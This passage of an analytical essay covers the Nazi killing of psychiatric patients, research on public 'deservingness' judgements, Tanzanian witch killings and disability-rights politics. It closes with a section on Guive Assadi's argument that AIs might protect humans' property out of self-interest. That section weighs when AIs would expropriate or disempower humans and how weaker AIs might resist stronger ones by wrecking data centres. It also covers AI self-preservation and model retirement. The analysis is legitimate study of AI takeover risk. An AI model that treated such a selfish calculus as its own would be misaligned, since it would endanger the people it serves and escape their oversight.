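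A reply to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how other parents felt twenty years later, when the government was killing patients without asking their families. But some relatives did welcome a death. In October 1941 one father wrote to a children's ward at Eichberg in Hesse, asking that his "dear boy" not suffer much longer.

Schmidt-Michel and Müller reject Aly's generalisation. In the files of 110 victims, they found only one relative who had tried to have a patient killed, a brother who was a doctor at a university psychiatric clinic. The letters to Weissenau mostly express fear, helplessness or protest. One father asked for a refund of the fees he had paid for the 39 days after his son was taken away, and added that people everywhere were speaking with horror of what went on at Grafeneck.

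These letters cannot show what most families thought. About 200 sets of correspondence survive for the 691 victims from Weissenau, and families who approved, or had stopped caring, had little reason to write. The fall in admissions is better evidence because it also reflects families who objected but never wrote. Looking after a seriously ill relative at home in wartime was hard, and families are unlikely to have done it if they had been content to let the state kill that relative. But these were mostly families who had not yet sent anyone to an institution, and the relatives of someone who had been in one for ten years may have felt differently.

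A lack of visits is also weak evidence that a family consented. In January 1941 a son of Rosa Krämer wrote to Weissenau after hearing that she had died. He said that her four sons were all at the front, that they had been too poor to visit her and that they had no room for her at home. The staff at Grafeneck had killed her six weeks earlier. T4 depended on many families asking few questions, but a family might stay quiet because of poverty, distance, fear or false letters, or because it approved. The surviving records do not show how common each reason was.

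### Why Hitler stopped the gassing

The organisers had already retreated once, in December 1940, when they closed Grafeneck after Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, intervened. Staff there had killed 10,654 people. Himmler was worried about unrest among the local population, but by then half of all institution patients in the far south of Germany were dead, so the centre had fewer people left to kill. The organisers moved the programme to other regions and opened a new killing centre at Hadamar in Hesse.

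Church leaders had so far protested mainly in private. In October 1940, for example, a pastor wrote to the Interior Ministry on behalf of Protestant clergy in Württemberg that the killings were an open secret and that families were begging the clergy to act. He received no answer. On 3 August 1941 Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, said in a sermon that he had reported the killings to the authorities as murder. He warned that if the state could kill people for being unproductive, everyone would be in danger once they grew old, as would injured workers and soldiers who came home badly wounded.

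Galen appealed to compassion and religious duty, and to the same self-interest that helps sustain pensions. Some soldiers had already reached his conclusion. A doctor at the Schussenried institution recalled that members of the armed forces had objected strongly to the killings, some because they had sick relatives and others because they feared for themselves.

Copies of the sermon spread across Germany, and British aircraft dropped it as a leaflet. Some Nazi officials wanted to hang Galen. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, warned that the government would then lose the support of Catholics in the region for the rest of the war, and Hitler decided to wait until the war was won to take revenge. On 24 August he ordered an end to the gassing of patients.

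Some historians have doubted that the sermon caused the halt. T4's planners had originally expected to kill about one German in a thousand, or roughly 70,000 people, so they may have reached their target. But the target seems to have grown by then. In January 1941 Goebbels wrote in his diary that 40,000 patients were gone and another 60,000 still had to go, and the programme stopped about 30,000 short of that total of 100,000. Another theory is that the regime needed the staff for its extermination camps in occupied Poland. Many later worked there, but most started months after the halt.

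The state of the war is a more convincing explanation, and it also helps explain why the sermon mattered. The invasion of the Soviet Union, begun in June, was slowing with heavy losses, and British bombers had badly damaged Münster in July. Hitler needed Catholic soldiers and factory workers to keep supporting the war. In many countries, people without wealth won heavier taxes on the rich when governments needed them to fight. Similarly, Galen's audience had more influence over Hitler in August 1941 than it would have had in peacetime. The protest was probably one important reason for the halt, although nobody can say whether it would have been enough without the military setbacks.

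### Killing patients without the buses

Hitler's halt order applied only to the central gassing programme. The killing of children continued, and from 1942 staff in many ordinary institutions also killed adults by sedative overdose or starvation. *Regionalisierter Patientenmord und Vernichtung im Osten*, a chapter by the historian Winfried Süß, estimates that between 72,000 and 117,000 psychiatric patients died in this second phase. More people may therefore have died after the halt than before it.

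The ability to work still affected how people were treated. In November 1942 the Bavarian Interior Ministry told institutions to give better food to patients who worked, at the expense of those who did not. After the halt, staff at Hartheim gassed up to 10,000 concentration camp prisoners because the SS considered them unfit for work. The killing also spread to residents of old people's homes, one of the groups Galen had warned about.

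These later deaths were much harder for relatives to recognise as murder. Patients grew weaker over several months in the same institution, and their death certificates gave plausible causes such as pneumonia or tuberculosis. Earlier victims had been taken away by bus and had died within days at places with a bad reputation. Of Bremer's 110 survivors, 27 died at Uchtspringe before the war ended. Some of these deaths may have been natural, but 18 of the 27 patients probably lived in the building where doctors killed children.

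Estimates of the number of victims vary with the territory they cover. Weindling estimates about 250,000. Pearce, in *Remembering the ‘Unwanted’ Victims*, counts about 200,000 in Germany and Austria and at least 100,000 elsewhere in occupied Europe.

The halt probably slowed the killing within Germany. T4 killed about 3,500 people a month for twenty months, while Süß's range implies between 1,800 and 2,900 a month from the start of 1942 to the end of the war. Part of the drop may be because fewer patients were still alive, but the protests probably saved some thousands of people, at least for a time, in addition to those whose relatives or doctors had got them out. Families and churches had made it politically damaging for the regime to gas patients in a way the public could see. They could not put similar pressure on doctors who killed by injection, and the regime kept those doctors in their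 posts.

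## Public beliefs about who deserves support

When Bishop Galen preached against the killing of patients, his listeners already believed that old people and wounded soldiers deserved care, so he could frighten them by warning that the state might kill these people next. Social scientists use the word "deservingness" for the public's judgement of whether a group ought to receive support. If such judgements are strong and stable, they might protect people who have no votes and no relatives to speak for them.

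### Five criteria

In 2000 the Dutch sociologist Wim van Oorschot proposed that people judge claimants by five criteria:

- control: whether they are to blame for being in need;
- attitude: whether they seem grateful and cooperative;
- reciprocity: whether they have contributed in the past or are trying to now;
- identity: whether they seem to belong to the same community as the person judging;
- need: how badly they need help.

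*Making the difference in social Europe* (Van Oorschot, 2006) uses a survey that asked Europeans how concerned they were about the living conditions of four groups. They were most concerned about older people, closely followed by sick and disabled people. They were less concerned about the unemployed, and least about immigrants. The order was much the same across countries and social classes.

The criteria fit this order well. Nobody can avoid ageing, and most old people have worked or raised children. An immigrant may be poorer than they are but has had less time to contribute and may seem like an outsider. Ephram Nestor, the deported Communist who lost his American pension, would have scored well on reciprocity but badly on identity.

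But self-interest would produce the same order. A 30-year-old born in Sweden will almost certainly grow old, may well become ill or disabled, has some chance of losing a job, and can never be an immigrant in Sweden. We therefore can't tell from a survey that only ranks the groups whether people favor a group because they think it deserves help or because they might need the same help themselves.

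It is also unclear how much these opinions affect what governments do. Van Oorschot found no clear relationship between a country's opinions and how much it spent on welfare or what kind of welfare system it had. He did find that people distinguished between the groups more sharply in poorer countries, in countries with less unemployment, and where they trusted each other and the state less. The unemployment result suggests that hard times do not always make people less generous, perhaps because people are quicker to blame someone for not having a job when jobs are plentiful.

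People may not admit to using all five criteria. In *Why deservingness theory needs qualitative research*, Laenen, Rossetti and van Oorschot studied focus groups in three countries with different welfare systems. Participants talked about control, reciprocity and need, but not about attitude or identity. Either identity matters less than the survey suggests, or people don't like to say in front of strangers that they would rather help people like themselves. The low ranking of immigrants makes the second explanation more likely, although some people may have ranked immigrants last because immigrants had contributed for fewer years.

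### How two sentences change opinions

Experiments can separate blame from some of the other explanations by describing the same kind of claimant in different ways. In one, described in the LSE's *Just two statements can make Americans and Scandinavians agree about social welfare* (2014), the political scientists Lene Aarøe and Michael Bang Petersen asked roughly a thousand people in each of Denmark and the United States whether the rules should be stricter for a man on welfare. Some learned nothing else about him. Others read that he had always worked until he was injured on the job and was keen to go back, and a third group read that he was healthy, had never had a regular job and did not want one.

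Without a description of the person receiving welfare, Americans favoured strict rules more than Danes did. When the recipient was described as either injured or lazy, the difference between the countries almost disappeared. Both groups wanted to help the injured man and reacted strongly against the lazy one. They seem to have disagreed about welfare partly because they imagined different people receiving it.

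Political beliefs may work similarly. *Who Deserves Help* (Petersen 2012) reports an earlier experiment in which egalitarians and their opponents disagreed about welfare recipients in general but agreed when judging particular recipients. Petersen takes this as evidence that these judgments come from instincts, older than any ideology, about sharing with people who make an effort. The experiments cannot establish that, because Danes and Americans also grow up with similar ideas about work. The results do not entirely rule out self-interest either, since a hard-working person can more easily imagine having an accident than becoming lazy.

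The basic result has held up well. *Deservingness Heuristik oder Automatismus* (Grand, Fink and Tiemann, 2023) reports a survey experiment in 23 countries that randomly varied a benefit claimant's apparent need, past contributions and control over their situation. These details consistently changed how willing people were to impose work requirements. In a survey of 3,916 Americans, Hope, Kleider and colleagues (2026) found that people were less inclined to help claimants with a university education. Most workers in many rich countries now have one, so a group can evidently lose some sympathy if it comes to seem more self-sufficient.

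Grand and colleagues point out that politicians can use such cues to change opinion about the welfare state. A government that wants to cut disability benefits can suggest that many claimants are not really disabled, without having to persuade voters that disabled people deserve less.

### Old women and bad harvests in Tanzania

Beliefs about who deserves support face a much harder test in western Tanzania than in surveys. A family there may have to support an old relative in a year when the crops fail, whereas survey respondents do not have to go hungry to help anyone. For *Poverty and Witch Killing*, Miguel (2005) asked officials in 67 villages of Meatu, a poor farming district, about every murder, drought and flood between 1992 and 2002. They reported 65 killings of people accused of witchcraft. Among the most recent victims in the villages with such a killing, 96% were women, 98% had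 relatives in the village, and the average age was about 58. The killers were typically relatives of the victim.

Droughts and floods reduced average income by about a quarter and roughly doubled the number of witch killings. Miguel's estimates imply that a village had about 0.075 witch killings in an ordinary year and 0.16 in a year of drought or flood. Other murders did not increase, so a general breakdown of order is unlikely to explain the rise.

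Epidemics led to no more witch killings than usual, even though local people blame witches for disease. Because epidemics did not reduce average income, this supports Miguel's view that loss of income was an important cause of the killings. It is also evidence against the theory that families respond to misfortune in general by killing a scapegoat. Villagers themselves explained the killings differently. When Miguel's team asked what accused witches had supposedly done, 95% of respondents mentioned causing a death and only 5% mentioned drought.

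Families were probably not choosing who would starve. Maize was cheap enough for even poor households to afford the minimum they needed, and nearly half the killings happened between May and July, when the new harvest was starting to come in. It is also less certain that bad weather caused the killings than it appears from the headline result. When Miguel allowed for years that were bad across the whole district, the estimated effect fell by a third and could have been due to chance.

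Most old women survived the bad years. Miguel calculates that a woman over 50 had about a 1 in 500 chance each year of being attacked as a suspected witch, fatally or not. Tanzanians did not generally believe that old women should die when food was short. In 1987 President Ali Hassan Mwinyi told a rally in the district that people were killing mothers and grandmothers who had always taken good care of them. This appeal to reciprocity would have made little sense to an audience that thought it owed its parents nothing.

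An accusation of witchcraft let people avoid this obligation. A grandmother who can no longer farm is in need through no fault of her own, but people who believed she was a witch could see her as someone who had harmed her neighbours and deserved punishment. Miguel suggests that sincere belief in the accusation helped killers to justify themselves, and that people tend to believe what suits their interests. If this is right, families could kill an old person without abandoning the norm of caring for the old, as long as they believed she was an exception.

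Old men lived under the same norm but were much safer. Many sat on the village council of elders, so they could give their households political influence. Women usually moved to their husband's village when they married, so they grew old far from the brothers, sisters and friends who might have defended them. The law did little to protect them. Courts convicted seven of the 1,622 people arrested over witch killings in the 1970s and 1980s. Religion News Service's *Vigilante killings in Tanzania spur a hunt for witch hunters* (2018) describes a mob that killed five women in the Tabora region in 2017, and a police chief who still had trouble finding witnesses willing to question the accusations.

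Miguel proposed paying old women a pension, so that their families would lose money if the women died. In South Africa's Northern Province, witch killings fell sharply after old people began receiving a pension in the early 1990s. Apartheid also ended around then, so the pension may not have been the cause.

### How other societies have treated the old

Miguel summarises three surveys of pre-industrial societies, in which over a third of the societies hastened the deaths of some old people by withholding food, abandoning them or killing them. How people treated the old often depended mainly on the food supply. UIA's *Gerontocide* entry cites a comparison of about 95 societies, of which 13 killed infirm old people and 9 abandoned them. That is at most 23%, a lower share than in the surveys Miguel summarises, perhaps because this comparison did not count withholding food.

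None of these percentages is reliable. Most ethnographers did not set out to study old age, and many recorded nothing about it. Suppose 30 accounts out of 100 describe how people treated the infirm, and 12 of those mention killing or abandonment. The rate is 40% if we leave out the other 70 accounts, and 12% if we assume that neither happened in the societies they cover. Leaving those accounts out probably gives too high a rate, because a visitor is more likely to write down a killing than an uneventful old age.

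Neighboring societies learn customs from each other, so ten Inuit groups are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Some reports are hearsay. A well-known Serbian story, in which a family invites the whole village to watch it kill an aged parent, is probably a legend. A society that abandoned an old woman once, during a famine, also counts the same as one that abandoned old people every winter.

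The anthropologist Anthony Glascock found in these records that many societies respected and supported old people who were still active, but might neglect or kill those who had become decrepit. *Status of Older People*, an encyclopedia entry on tribal societies, notes that only about 3% of a village's population is over 65 and that those who live that long are often exceptionally fit. Respect for such elders is therefore weak evidence that a society would look after people who could do nothing for it. Some families in parts of southern India still kill frail old relatives by a custom that includes a long oil bath. This is illegal, but some of their neighbours regard it as mercy.

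### How disabled Americans won enforceable rights

Disabled people have long ranked near the top in surveys of deservingness, but for much of the twentieth century this brought them charity and special institutions and few rights. People who felt sorry for a child in a wheelchair did not necessarily think the local school should build a ramp. In 1975 the United States Congress found that public schools were completely excluding about a million disabled children.

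Congress had already passed a law that could have changed this. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 prohibited discrimination against disabled people in any programme that received federal money. Congressional staff had copied the wording from the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and the section attracted almost no debate. But the government took four years to issue the regulations that told schools and hospitals what they had to do, and it kept delaying even after a disabled man sued and won a court order.

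In 1977 a coalition of disability organisations feared that the new Carter administration was about to weaken the regulations, and gave it until early April to sign them. When the administration did not, disabled people occupied the responsible department's offices in several cities. In Washington officials refused to let food in, and the protesters left after about a day. In San Francisco more than a hundred people stayed for over three weeks, some without the equipment or carers they needed. The Black Panther Party brought them hot meals, and two members of Congress held a hearing inside the building. On 28 April the department's head, Joseph Califano, signed the regulations largely as his predecessors had drafted them.

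Sympathy had been enough to get a sentence into a law when the sentence cost nothing, but not enough to make the government carry it out. Sympathy probably helped the occupation succeed, since few politicians would want the evening news to show police dragging people out of wheelchairs.

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 extended these protections to private employers, shops and transport. It passed by 377 votes to 28 in the House of Representatives and 91 to 6 in the Senate. Widely shared beliefs probably don't fully explain these majorities. The bill took two years to pass, and in March 1990 about 60 people left their wheelchairs and crawled up the steps of the Capitol because it seemed to have stalled. It also had advocates inside Congress, including its chief Senate sponsor, Tom Harkin, who had a deaf brother.

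The Act's exclusions closely match the criterion of control. Congress excluded current users of illegal drugs, compulsive gamblers, kleptomaniacs and pyromaniacs. It also excluded transsexual people, who had few defenders in the Senate and whom many Americans then regarded as immoral. These groups could have benefited from the same legal protection, but voters were more likely to blame them or see them as outsiders.

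The Act let disabled people enforce the rules themselves. A customer who cannot get into a shop can sue its owner, whatever the public thinks of disabled people. But the right is mainly to equal treatment, so it does not provide an income for someone who cannot work.

The United Nations convention on the rights of disabled people, adopted in 2006, formally grants broader rights. According to the preamble to Spain's *Ley 4/2026, de 1 de octubre* (2026), these cover legal capacity, independent living, accessibility, and an adequate standard of living with social protection. Disability organisations helped to draft the convention. Spain ratified it in 2007, changed its constitution to match in 2024, and passed the 2026 law to put the new wording into effect. The convention has less force where a government resists. In 2016 the UN committee that monitors it concluded that British benefit cuts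 had led to grave or systematic violations of disabled people's rights. The British government rejected the finding and kept the cuts.

### Argentina's disability law

In 2025 the Argentine Congress passed a law that declared an emergency in disability care and increased pensions and payments to care providers. President Javier Milei, who had cut public spending severely, vetoed it on 4 August because of its cost. The lower house voted 172 to 73 to override the veto. The Senate followed on 4 September, 63 to 7, according to Reuters' *Argentina lawmakers overturn Milei veto, raising stakes before elections* (2025). An override requires two thirds of the votes in each house. Congress had not overridden a veto for 22 years, according to International IDEA's *Congress overturns presidential veto and approves emergency law on disability* (2025).

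These votes reflected more than sympathy. The opposition controlled the Senate, an election was approaching, and in late August the media had published recordings in which the head of the disability agency allegedly discussed bribery. On the same day that the lower house voted to save the disability law, it fell just short of the two thirds it needed to save an increase in old-age pensions. That result is hard to reconcile with the deservingness rankings, in which older people usually come slightly above disabled people. However, the pension increase would have cost considerably more.

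After losing the vote, the government withheld the money, saying it would not apply the law until Congress specified how to pay for it. Disability organisations returned to court and resumed their street protests. In September 2026, with the emergency due to end in December, the opposition tried to extend it. The government then prepared its own bill to prevent the extension, according to El Ágora Digital's *LLA busca voltear la Ley de Emergencia en Discapacidad con un proyecto* (2026). On 19 November the Senate passed a permanent law by 71 votes to none. The law keeps almost all the benefits that Milei had vetoed, according to La Capital's *El Senado aprobó por unanimidad una ley permanente de discapacidad* (2026).

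Milei's party did well in the October 2025 election, so the government was stronger in Congress than at the time of the veto. A lack of seats therefore does not explain why it gave way. Sieira (2026), in *Se aprobó por unanimidad la Ley de Discapacidad*, attributes the change to pressure from the opposition and from the government's own allies. An opposition senator said the law existed because disabled people had protested. Other senators quoted Pope Leo XIV, who had said on a visit to a home for disabled people that a country's progress depends on how well it welcomes them.

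Public sympathy probably changed little in fifteen months, so the protests and lawsuits better explain why the government vetoed the benefits in 2025 and supported them in 2026. But sympathy helps explain why no senator voted against the new law. According to El Litoral's *Aprobaron la nueva ley de Discapacidad y reclamaron que el Gobierno cumpla* (2026), even Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, defended the government's record by pointing to fraudulent disability certificates, but admitted that the authorities had made people prove their disability repeatedly. The law still needs funding, and another senator warned that it would be worth little unless Congress changed the budget.

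### The British retreat of 2025

In March 2025 Britain's Labour government proposed to save about £5 billion a year on sickness and disability benefits. It would do this mostly by tightening the rules for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which helps disabled adults with extra costs whether or not they work. Official forecasters expected about 800,000 people to lose PIP or fail to qualify by the end of the decade, leaving each of them £4,500 a year worse off on average.

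More than 120 Labour members of parliament signed an amendment to stop the bill, enough to defeat the government despite its large majority. In late June ministers offered to apply the stricter rules only to new claimants. This was not enough, and on 1 July, during the debate, they postponed the changes to PIP until after a review by the disability minister, Stephen Timms.

The Timms Review of disability benefits reported in November 2026. Disabled people helped to write it, and its remit did not include finding savings (Gopal, 2026, *The future of Personal Independence Payments*). It recommended a new assessment but said claimants should continue to receive cash (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026, *Timms Review recommends overhaul of disability benefits system*). The government immediately accepted two proposals, a faster route for people with severe conditions and fewer repeat assessments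 for people who will not get better. Both help the claimants the public is least likely to suspect of exaggerating. Ministers have promised detailed plans for the rest in the new year, and the Institute for Government expects that Prime Minister Andy Burnham will have to choose whom to put first (2026, *The Timms review tees up difficult health and disability benefits decisions*).

One cut survived the rebellion of 2025. People who are too ill to work can receive an addition to Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people with low incomes. The government kept this addition at about £97 a week for everyone who already received it, but since April 2026 most new claimants have received about £50, with exceptions for terminal illness and the most severe lifelong conditions. Two people with the same illness, work record and needs can therefore receive amounts that differ by more than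 £2,400 a year, depending on when they became ill.

Those two people don't differ on any criterion of deservingness. But the first was already receiving the money in 2025, and could write to a member of parliament or join a campaign to keep it. The second may have been healthy then and seen no reason to think the bill would affect them.

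## Whether AIs would protect the obsolete in order to protect themselves

AIs may have more foresight than a healthy person who sees no reason to defend sickness benefits. Guive Assadi argues that an AI that can earn a living today will eventually become obsolete, as newer AIs outperform it at every paid task. It will then live on its savings, as idle humans already do, and the newer AIs will decide whether it can keep those savings. An AI that expects this has a reason to leave humans' property alone.

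Assadi assumes that a large expropriation frightens all other owners, who then work and invest less because they may be next. To give AIs the same fear, Assadi would let them earn wages, make contracts and own anything a person can own. They would then have reason to heed the pastor Martin Niemöller's poem about people who stayed silent while the Nazis came for others. Niemöller himself supported Hitler at first, and became a dissident only when the regime turned on Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation.

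Salib and Goldstein (2026) also want AIs to be able to make contracts and hold property. They argue that without such rights, humans and AIs would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move, whatever the other does, is to destroy or permanently disempower it. Assadi reads their proposal as relying on AIs wanting to hire humans for jobs such as maintaining data centres. Assadi's version has to work even for pure rentiers with no services to offer. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Give AIs a stake in the future*, argues similarly that human shareholdings will matter only if AIs find it in their interest to follow existing laws.

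### Humans, then A, B and C

In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of Daniel Filan's AI risk podcast AXRP, Assadi described a future economy with three kinds of AI. The A systems are the weakest, the B systems are better and the C systems are the best, but all three have work. Humans are less capable than the A systems and have no work. They live on the returns from land and companies, though they no longer own any AIs. If the AIs took the humans' property, Assadi said, the A systems would realise that they could be next.

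Filan argued that the AIs could draw an obvious line by cutting out everyone who is useless and keeping everyone who is even slightly useful, since the A systems still produce something and the humans do not. Assadi replied that better systems will eventually take over the A systems' last jobs, leaving the A systems in exactly the humans' position, with savings and nothing to sell. By then, the A systems will have helped to establish that the useless can lose everything.

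Assadi did not want to rely much on the comparison with human retirees, because people have norms about the old that AIs may lack. Assadi also suggested that AIs might want to retire and enjoy their wealth, but did not rely on this either. Filan pointed out that a company building an AI to work would prefer that it not want to retire. The argument requires only that an AI stops earning and still wants to keep what it owns.

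Assadi concludes that large societies protect property because it helps people to coordinate, not because of human instincts. Hunter-gatherers, for example, commonly make successful hunters share their kills, and may ridicule, ostracise or even murder one who refuses. Assadi thinks coordination could be just as good a reason for AIs to protect property.

### AIs that expect to stay useful

An AI that can keep improving itself may never become obsolete. Assadi anticipated this objection and asked why humans could not keep improving themselves too. Filan answered that engineers can inspect an AI's workings and design it from the start to accept upgrades, whereas brains did not evolve to accept them. Assadi suggested that a digital copy of a human brain would be about as easy to modify as an AI.

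Assadi may be right about that, but the argument that AIs would protect the obsolete to protect themselves still fails. If upgrades keep both humans and AIs in work, humans do not need protection as idle owners. If upgrades work only for AIs, a rule against the idle would not threaten them.

Filan also suggested that progress might stop once engineers had got all they could out of each atom. Assadi thought this was far off, and added that economies change for social reasons as well. The AIs best at making one fashionable wristband may not be the best at making the next. This seems a weak source of obsolescence. An AI that designs engines as well as physics allows could probably learn to make wristbands. An AI might lose one job when fashions change, but it would be obsolete only if it lost them all.

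A known end to progress would have the same effect as a known last generation in the pension model. If nothing would ever surpass the C systems, they would have no selfish reason to protect anyone who had stopped working, so the A and B systems would gain nothing by sparing the humans. A merely possible end would again do much less damage.

Assadi makes a different argument about AIs that will never become obsolete. Filan imagined that such systems did 60% of all work and weaker AIs did the other 40%. Assadi replied that if the strongest systems took the humans' property, the weaker ones might respond with a kind of general strike. They would not need to organise it, because any worker whose savings might be taken will want higher pay.

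Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the weaker AIs' computers, an option that human conquerors never had. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could wreck their own data centre first, since computers are easier to break than land. An economy would probably also still need small, cheap models for repetitive work, so the conquerors would have to replace the ones they destroyed. Filan thought that people or AIs with very valuable computers would guard them better. Neither could settle the question.

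In this version of the argument, humans would be safe because the A and B systems had bargaining power. That safety would last only as long as the strongest AIs needed those systems, just as the French poor most threatened the rich while the government needed soldiers.

None of this would restrain a single AI that could do everything for itself. Assadi accepts this, and at the start of 2026 put the chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AIs rapidly improve their own software, at 5–10%. Such an explosion would require each doubling of total research effort to more than double software efficiency. Assadi thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI research has recently met this condition, but expects lower returns when researchers cannot add computers or collect new data from outside. Assadi puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at 5–10% if AIs have property rights,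 and perhaps twice that if they do not.

### The pension threshold for an AI

In the earlier pension example, a worker gains by paying if the chance of collecting, p, is at least about 0.27. An AI faces the same choice if it would have 100 after taking its share of the humans' property and 75 after leaving them alone, and will need savings of 25 once it is obsolete. For the AI, p is the chance that sparing the humans now will save its own property later. This requires four things:

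- the AI becomes obsolete;
- it still exists afterwards, and still wants things that money can buy;
- it owns property at that point;
- newer AIs leave this property alone because it spared the humans, and would otherwise have taken it.

We find p by multiplying the chances of the four conditions, each given that the earlier ones hold. If all four chances are 80%, p is 0.41 and the AI does better by sparing the humans. If all four are 70%, p is 0.24 and the AI does better by taking their property. So the argument can fail even if each condition is fairly likely.

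| What the AI expects | p | Its selfish choice |
|---|---|---|
| An 80% chance of each condition | 0.41 | Spare the humans |
| The same, but only a 50% chance of ever becoming obsolete | 0.26 | Take their property, narrowly |
| The same as the first, but only a 10% chance of owning anything by then | 0.05 | Take their property |
| The same as the first, but newer AIs will ignore what happened to humans | 0 | Take their property |

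A retired worker is still the same person, but it is less clear what would become of an obsolete AI. It might end when its owner switches it off, sit in storage without running, or regard a successor with the same goals as a good enough continuation of itself. In the last case, it could give its savings to the successor and would not need anyone's protection.

The condition about property conflicts with another part of Assadi's proposal. Filan asked why companies would pay to build AIs that could demand wages. Assadi's simplest answer was that a company could train its AIs to hand over most or all of their wages voluntarily. But an AI that gives away everything it earns has no savings to lose. Assadi also considered letting the company own part of the AI's income, and Filan mentioned a 10% tax. A tax that low would leave the AI with plenty to protect but might not repay the cost of training.

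Filan objected that if companies can train AIs to give their money away, humans hardly need property rights for protection. Assadi replied that AIs' values may drift over many generations, so property rights could protect humans once alignment (making AIs want what their makers intend) weakens. That could happen, but only if later AIs start keeping their wages before they stop caring about humans.

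### Whether newer AIs would treat humans as a precedent

The last of the four conditions is the hardest to assess, because newer AIs could see humans as a separate case. AIs could reassure one another by exempting any AI that had ever held a job, much as the organisers of the Nazi killing programme at first exempted the old and the war-wounded. The exemption for the old did not last, so AIs may not be able to rely on a similar one. But such distinctions can last for generations. The American slave states kept white people's property fairly secure while denying slaves any, and white owners had no reason to fear becoming slaves themselves.

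Assadi doubts that AIs would divide the world into AIs and humans, because most possible divisions between groups do not lead to war and mixed coalitions may be more natural while humans and AIs work in the same organisations. Working together is a good reason to expect mixed coalitions while humans still have jobs, but the argument is less persuasive once they have none, which is when they would depend on it being right. Assadi adds that denying AIs rights would give them a common grievance, and that slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate massacres of free people.

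Filan applied the argument to humans, saying that if fear of stronger successors makes people treat the weak better, those who expect powerful AIs should stop killing pigs. Assadi replied that pigs do not observe a rule against killing, and that most people have never thought about AIs judging them, whereas AIs will know from the beginning that other AIs will succeed them. Filan's impression was that people who work on AI risk are more likely than the general public to be vegetarian, but that most still eat meat.

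These people expect something to surpass them and have thought about it for years, so they are about the closest thing to a test of the argument. It is a poor test, because it relies on one person's impression and because many of them may doubt that AIs will care how humans treated pigs. But an AI could likewise doubt that its successors will care how it treated humans.

AIs could keep complete records of who took part in an expropriation and why. This would give them an advantage over the generations in a pension scheme, who may know too little about the past to tell whether people refused to pay out of greed or as justified punishment.

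Even so, a single breach might bring down the whole arrangement. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of expropriating humans, and that once one had begun, the rest would have less reason to hold back. If a hundred AIs decided independently, there would be about a 39% chance that at least one began, the same figure as in Caplan's objection to Hanson. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and hoped that AIs would police one another. A rule that one theft ends everybody's rights would be a strong deterrent, but one rogue AI could then ruin the system. Under the milder rule that Rangel described for pensions, only the AIs that had taken part would lose their property.

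Assadi's own historical example shows how a powerful group can tolerate the harm that a bad precedent does to it. Under President Thomas Jefferson, the United States pressed the Cherokees to take up modern farming and give up the land they would no longer need. President Andrew Jackson's government later broke its treaties with them, took their remaining land and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi calls this irrational, because tribes further west then had good reason not to trust American offers, which made later wars worse. Assadi is probably right about the harm, but the United States took most of the western tribes' land as well.

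Assadi concedes that Jefferson's plan was economically rational, though not necessarily just. This matters because AIs could avoid setting a precedent of total expropriation and still press humans to sell most of what they own on bad terms, leaving them enough to live on.

### How much the humans own

The threshold of 0.27 depends on the assumption that an extra unit of money matters less to an AI that already has a lot. Most people value money this way, but an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, one of Assadi's examples, would value every unit equally.

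Suppose humans own 20% of all wealth, and the AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. An AI that had 8 would then have 10. Suppose too that taking part gives it a chance p of losing everything when it becomes obsolete, while an AI that spares the humans is safe. If it saves everything until then, it can expect to keep:

10 × (1 − p)

If p is more than 0.2, this is less than 8, so the AI should leave the humans alone. If humans owned 60%, an AI that had 4 would end up with 10, and p would have to be more than 0.6. In this example, the threshold always equals the humans' share of wealth.

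*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require people to use it for the mice's benefit. It predicts that the humans would soon hold almost all the power, even if nobody can say when or how they would take it. The example is persuasive partly because the mice own so much. People would have less reason to overturn the law if the mice owned only a thousandth of the city and robbing them put everyone else's property at risk.

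Assadi expects AIs to earn more than humans, invest the money and eventually own most property. If so, this reason for sparing humans would grow stronger as humans became relatively poorer. Humans would be in most danger if AIs stopped needing them while humans still owned most of the world, which could happen if AI progress were very fast.

The calculation leaves out Assadi's premise that expropriation damages the economy. If seizing the humans' 20% also made everyone else work less and reduced total wealth by 20%, the AIs would gain nothing, even if p were zero. But taking property from people who do no work might disrupt production much less, particularly if working AIs believed they would be spared.

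### What companies do with retired models

Companies already replace AI systems every few months and have to decide what to do with the old ones. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page for developers lists when each of the company's models will retire, after which requests to it fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 retired on 30 November 2026, fourteen months after its release, and Claude Opus 4.5 is due to retire in January 2027. Assadi had used Opus 4.5 as an example of a system for which property rights did not yet make sense, because its goals did not persist from one situation to another.

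Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises that the company will keep every released model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic also promised to interview models when it retires them and record their preferences, but did not promise to act on them. It was only exploring ways for past models to pursue their own interests. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that he had seen nothing comparable from other AI companies.

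Paying users can still talk to Claude Opus 3, which retired in January 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company also gave the model a newsletter for its essays, because it had asked in its interview for a way to share its thoughts. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because many users and employees were fond of it. The company made no similar promise to other models, since the cost of keeping models available rises with their number.

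OpenAI (2026) gave only user-related reasons for retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and newer models had the qualities users liked in it. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o once before, then brought it back for some months because some subscribers objected. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* lists GPT-5.1 as leaving ChatGPT a month after GPT-4o, though developers could still use the retired models.

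These are decisions by human companies about systems that own nothing, so they are almost no evidence of how AIs would treat idle humans. Storing weights also costs a company very little compared with letting the obsolete keep land and shares. If an AI expected the same treatment from its successors, it could be fairly confident of continuing to exist in some form, but it would expect to own nothing, so its p would be close to zero.

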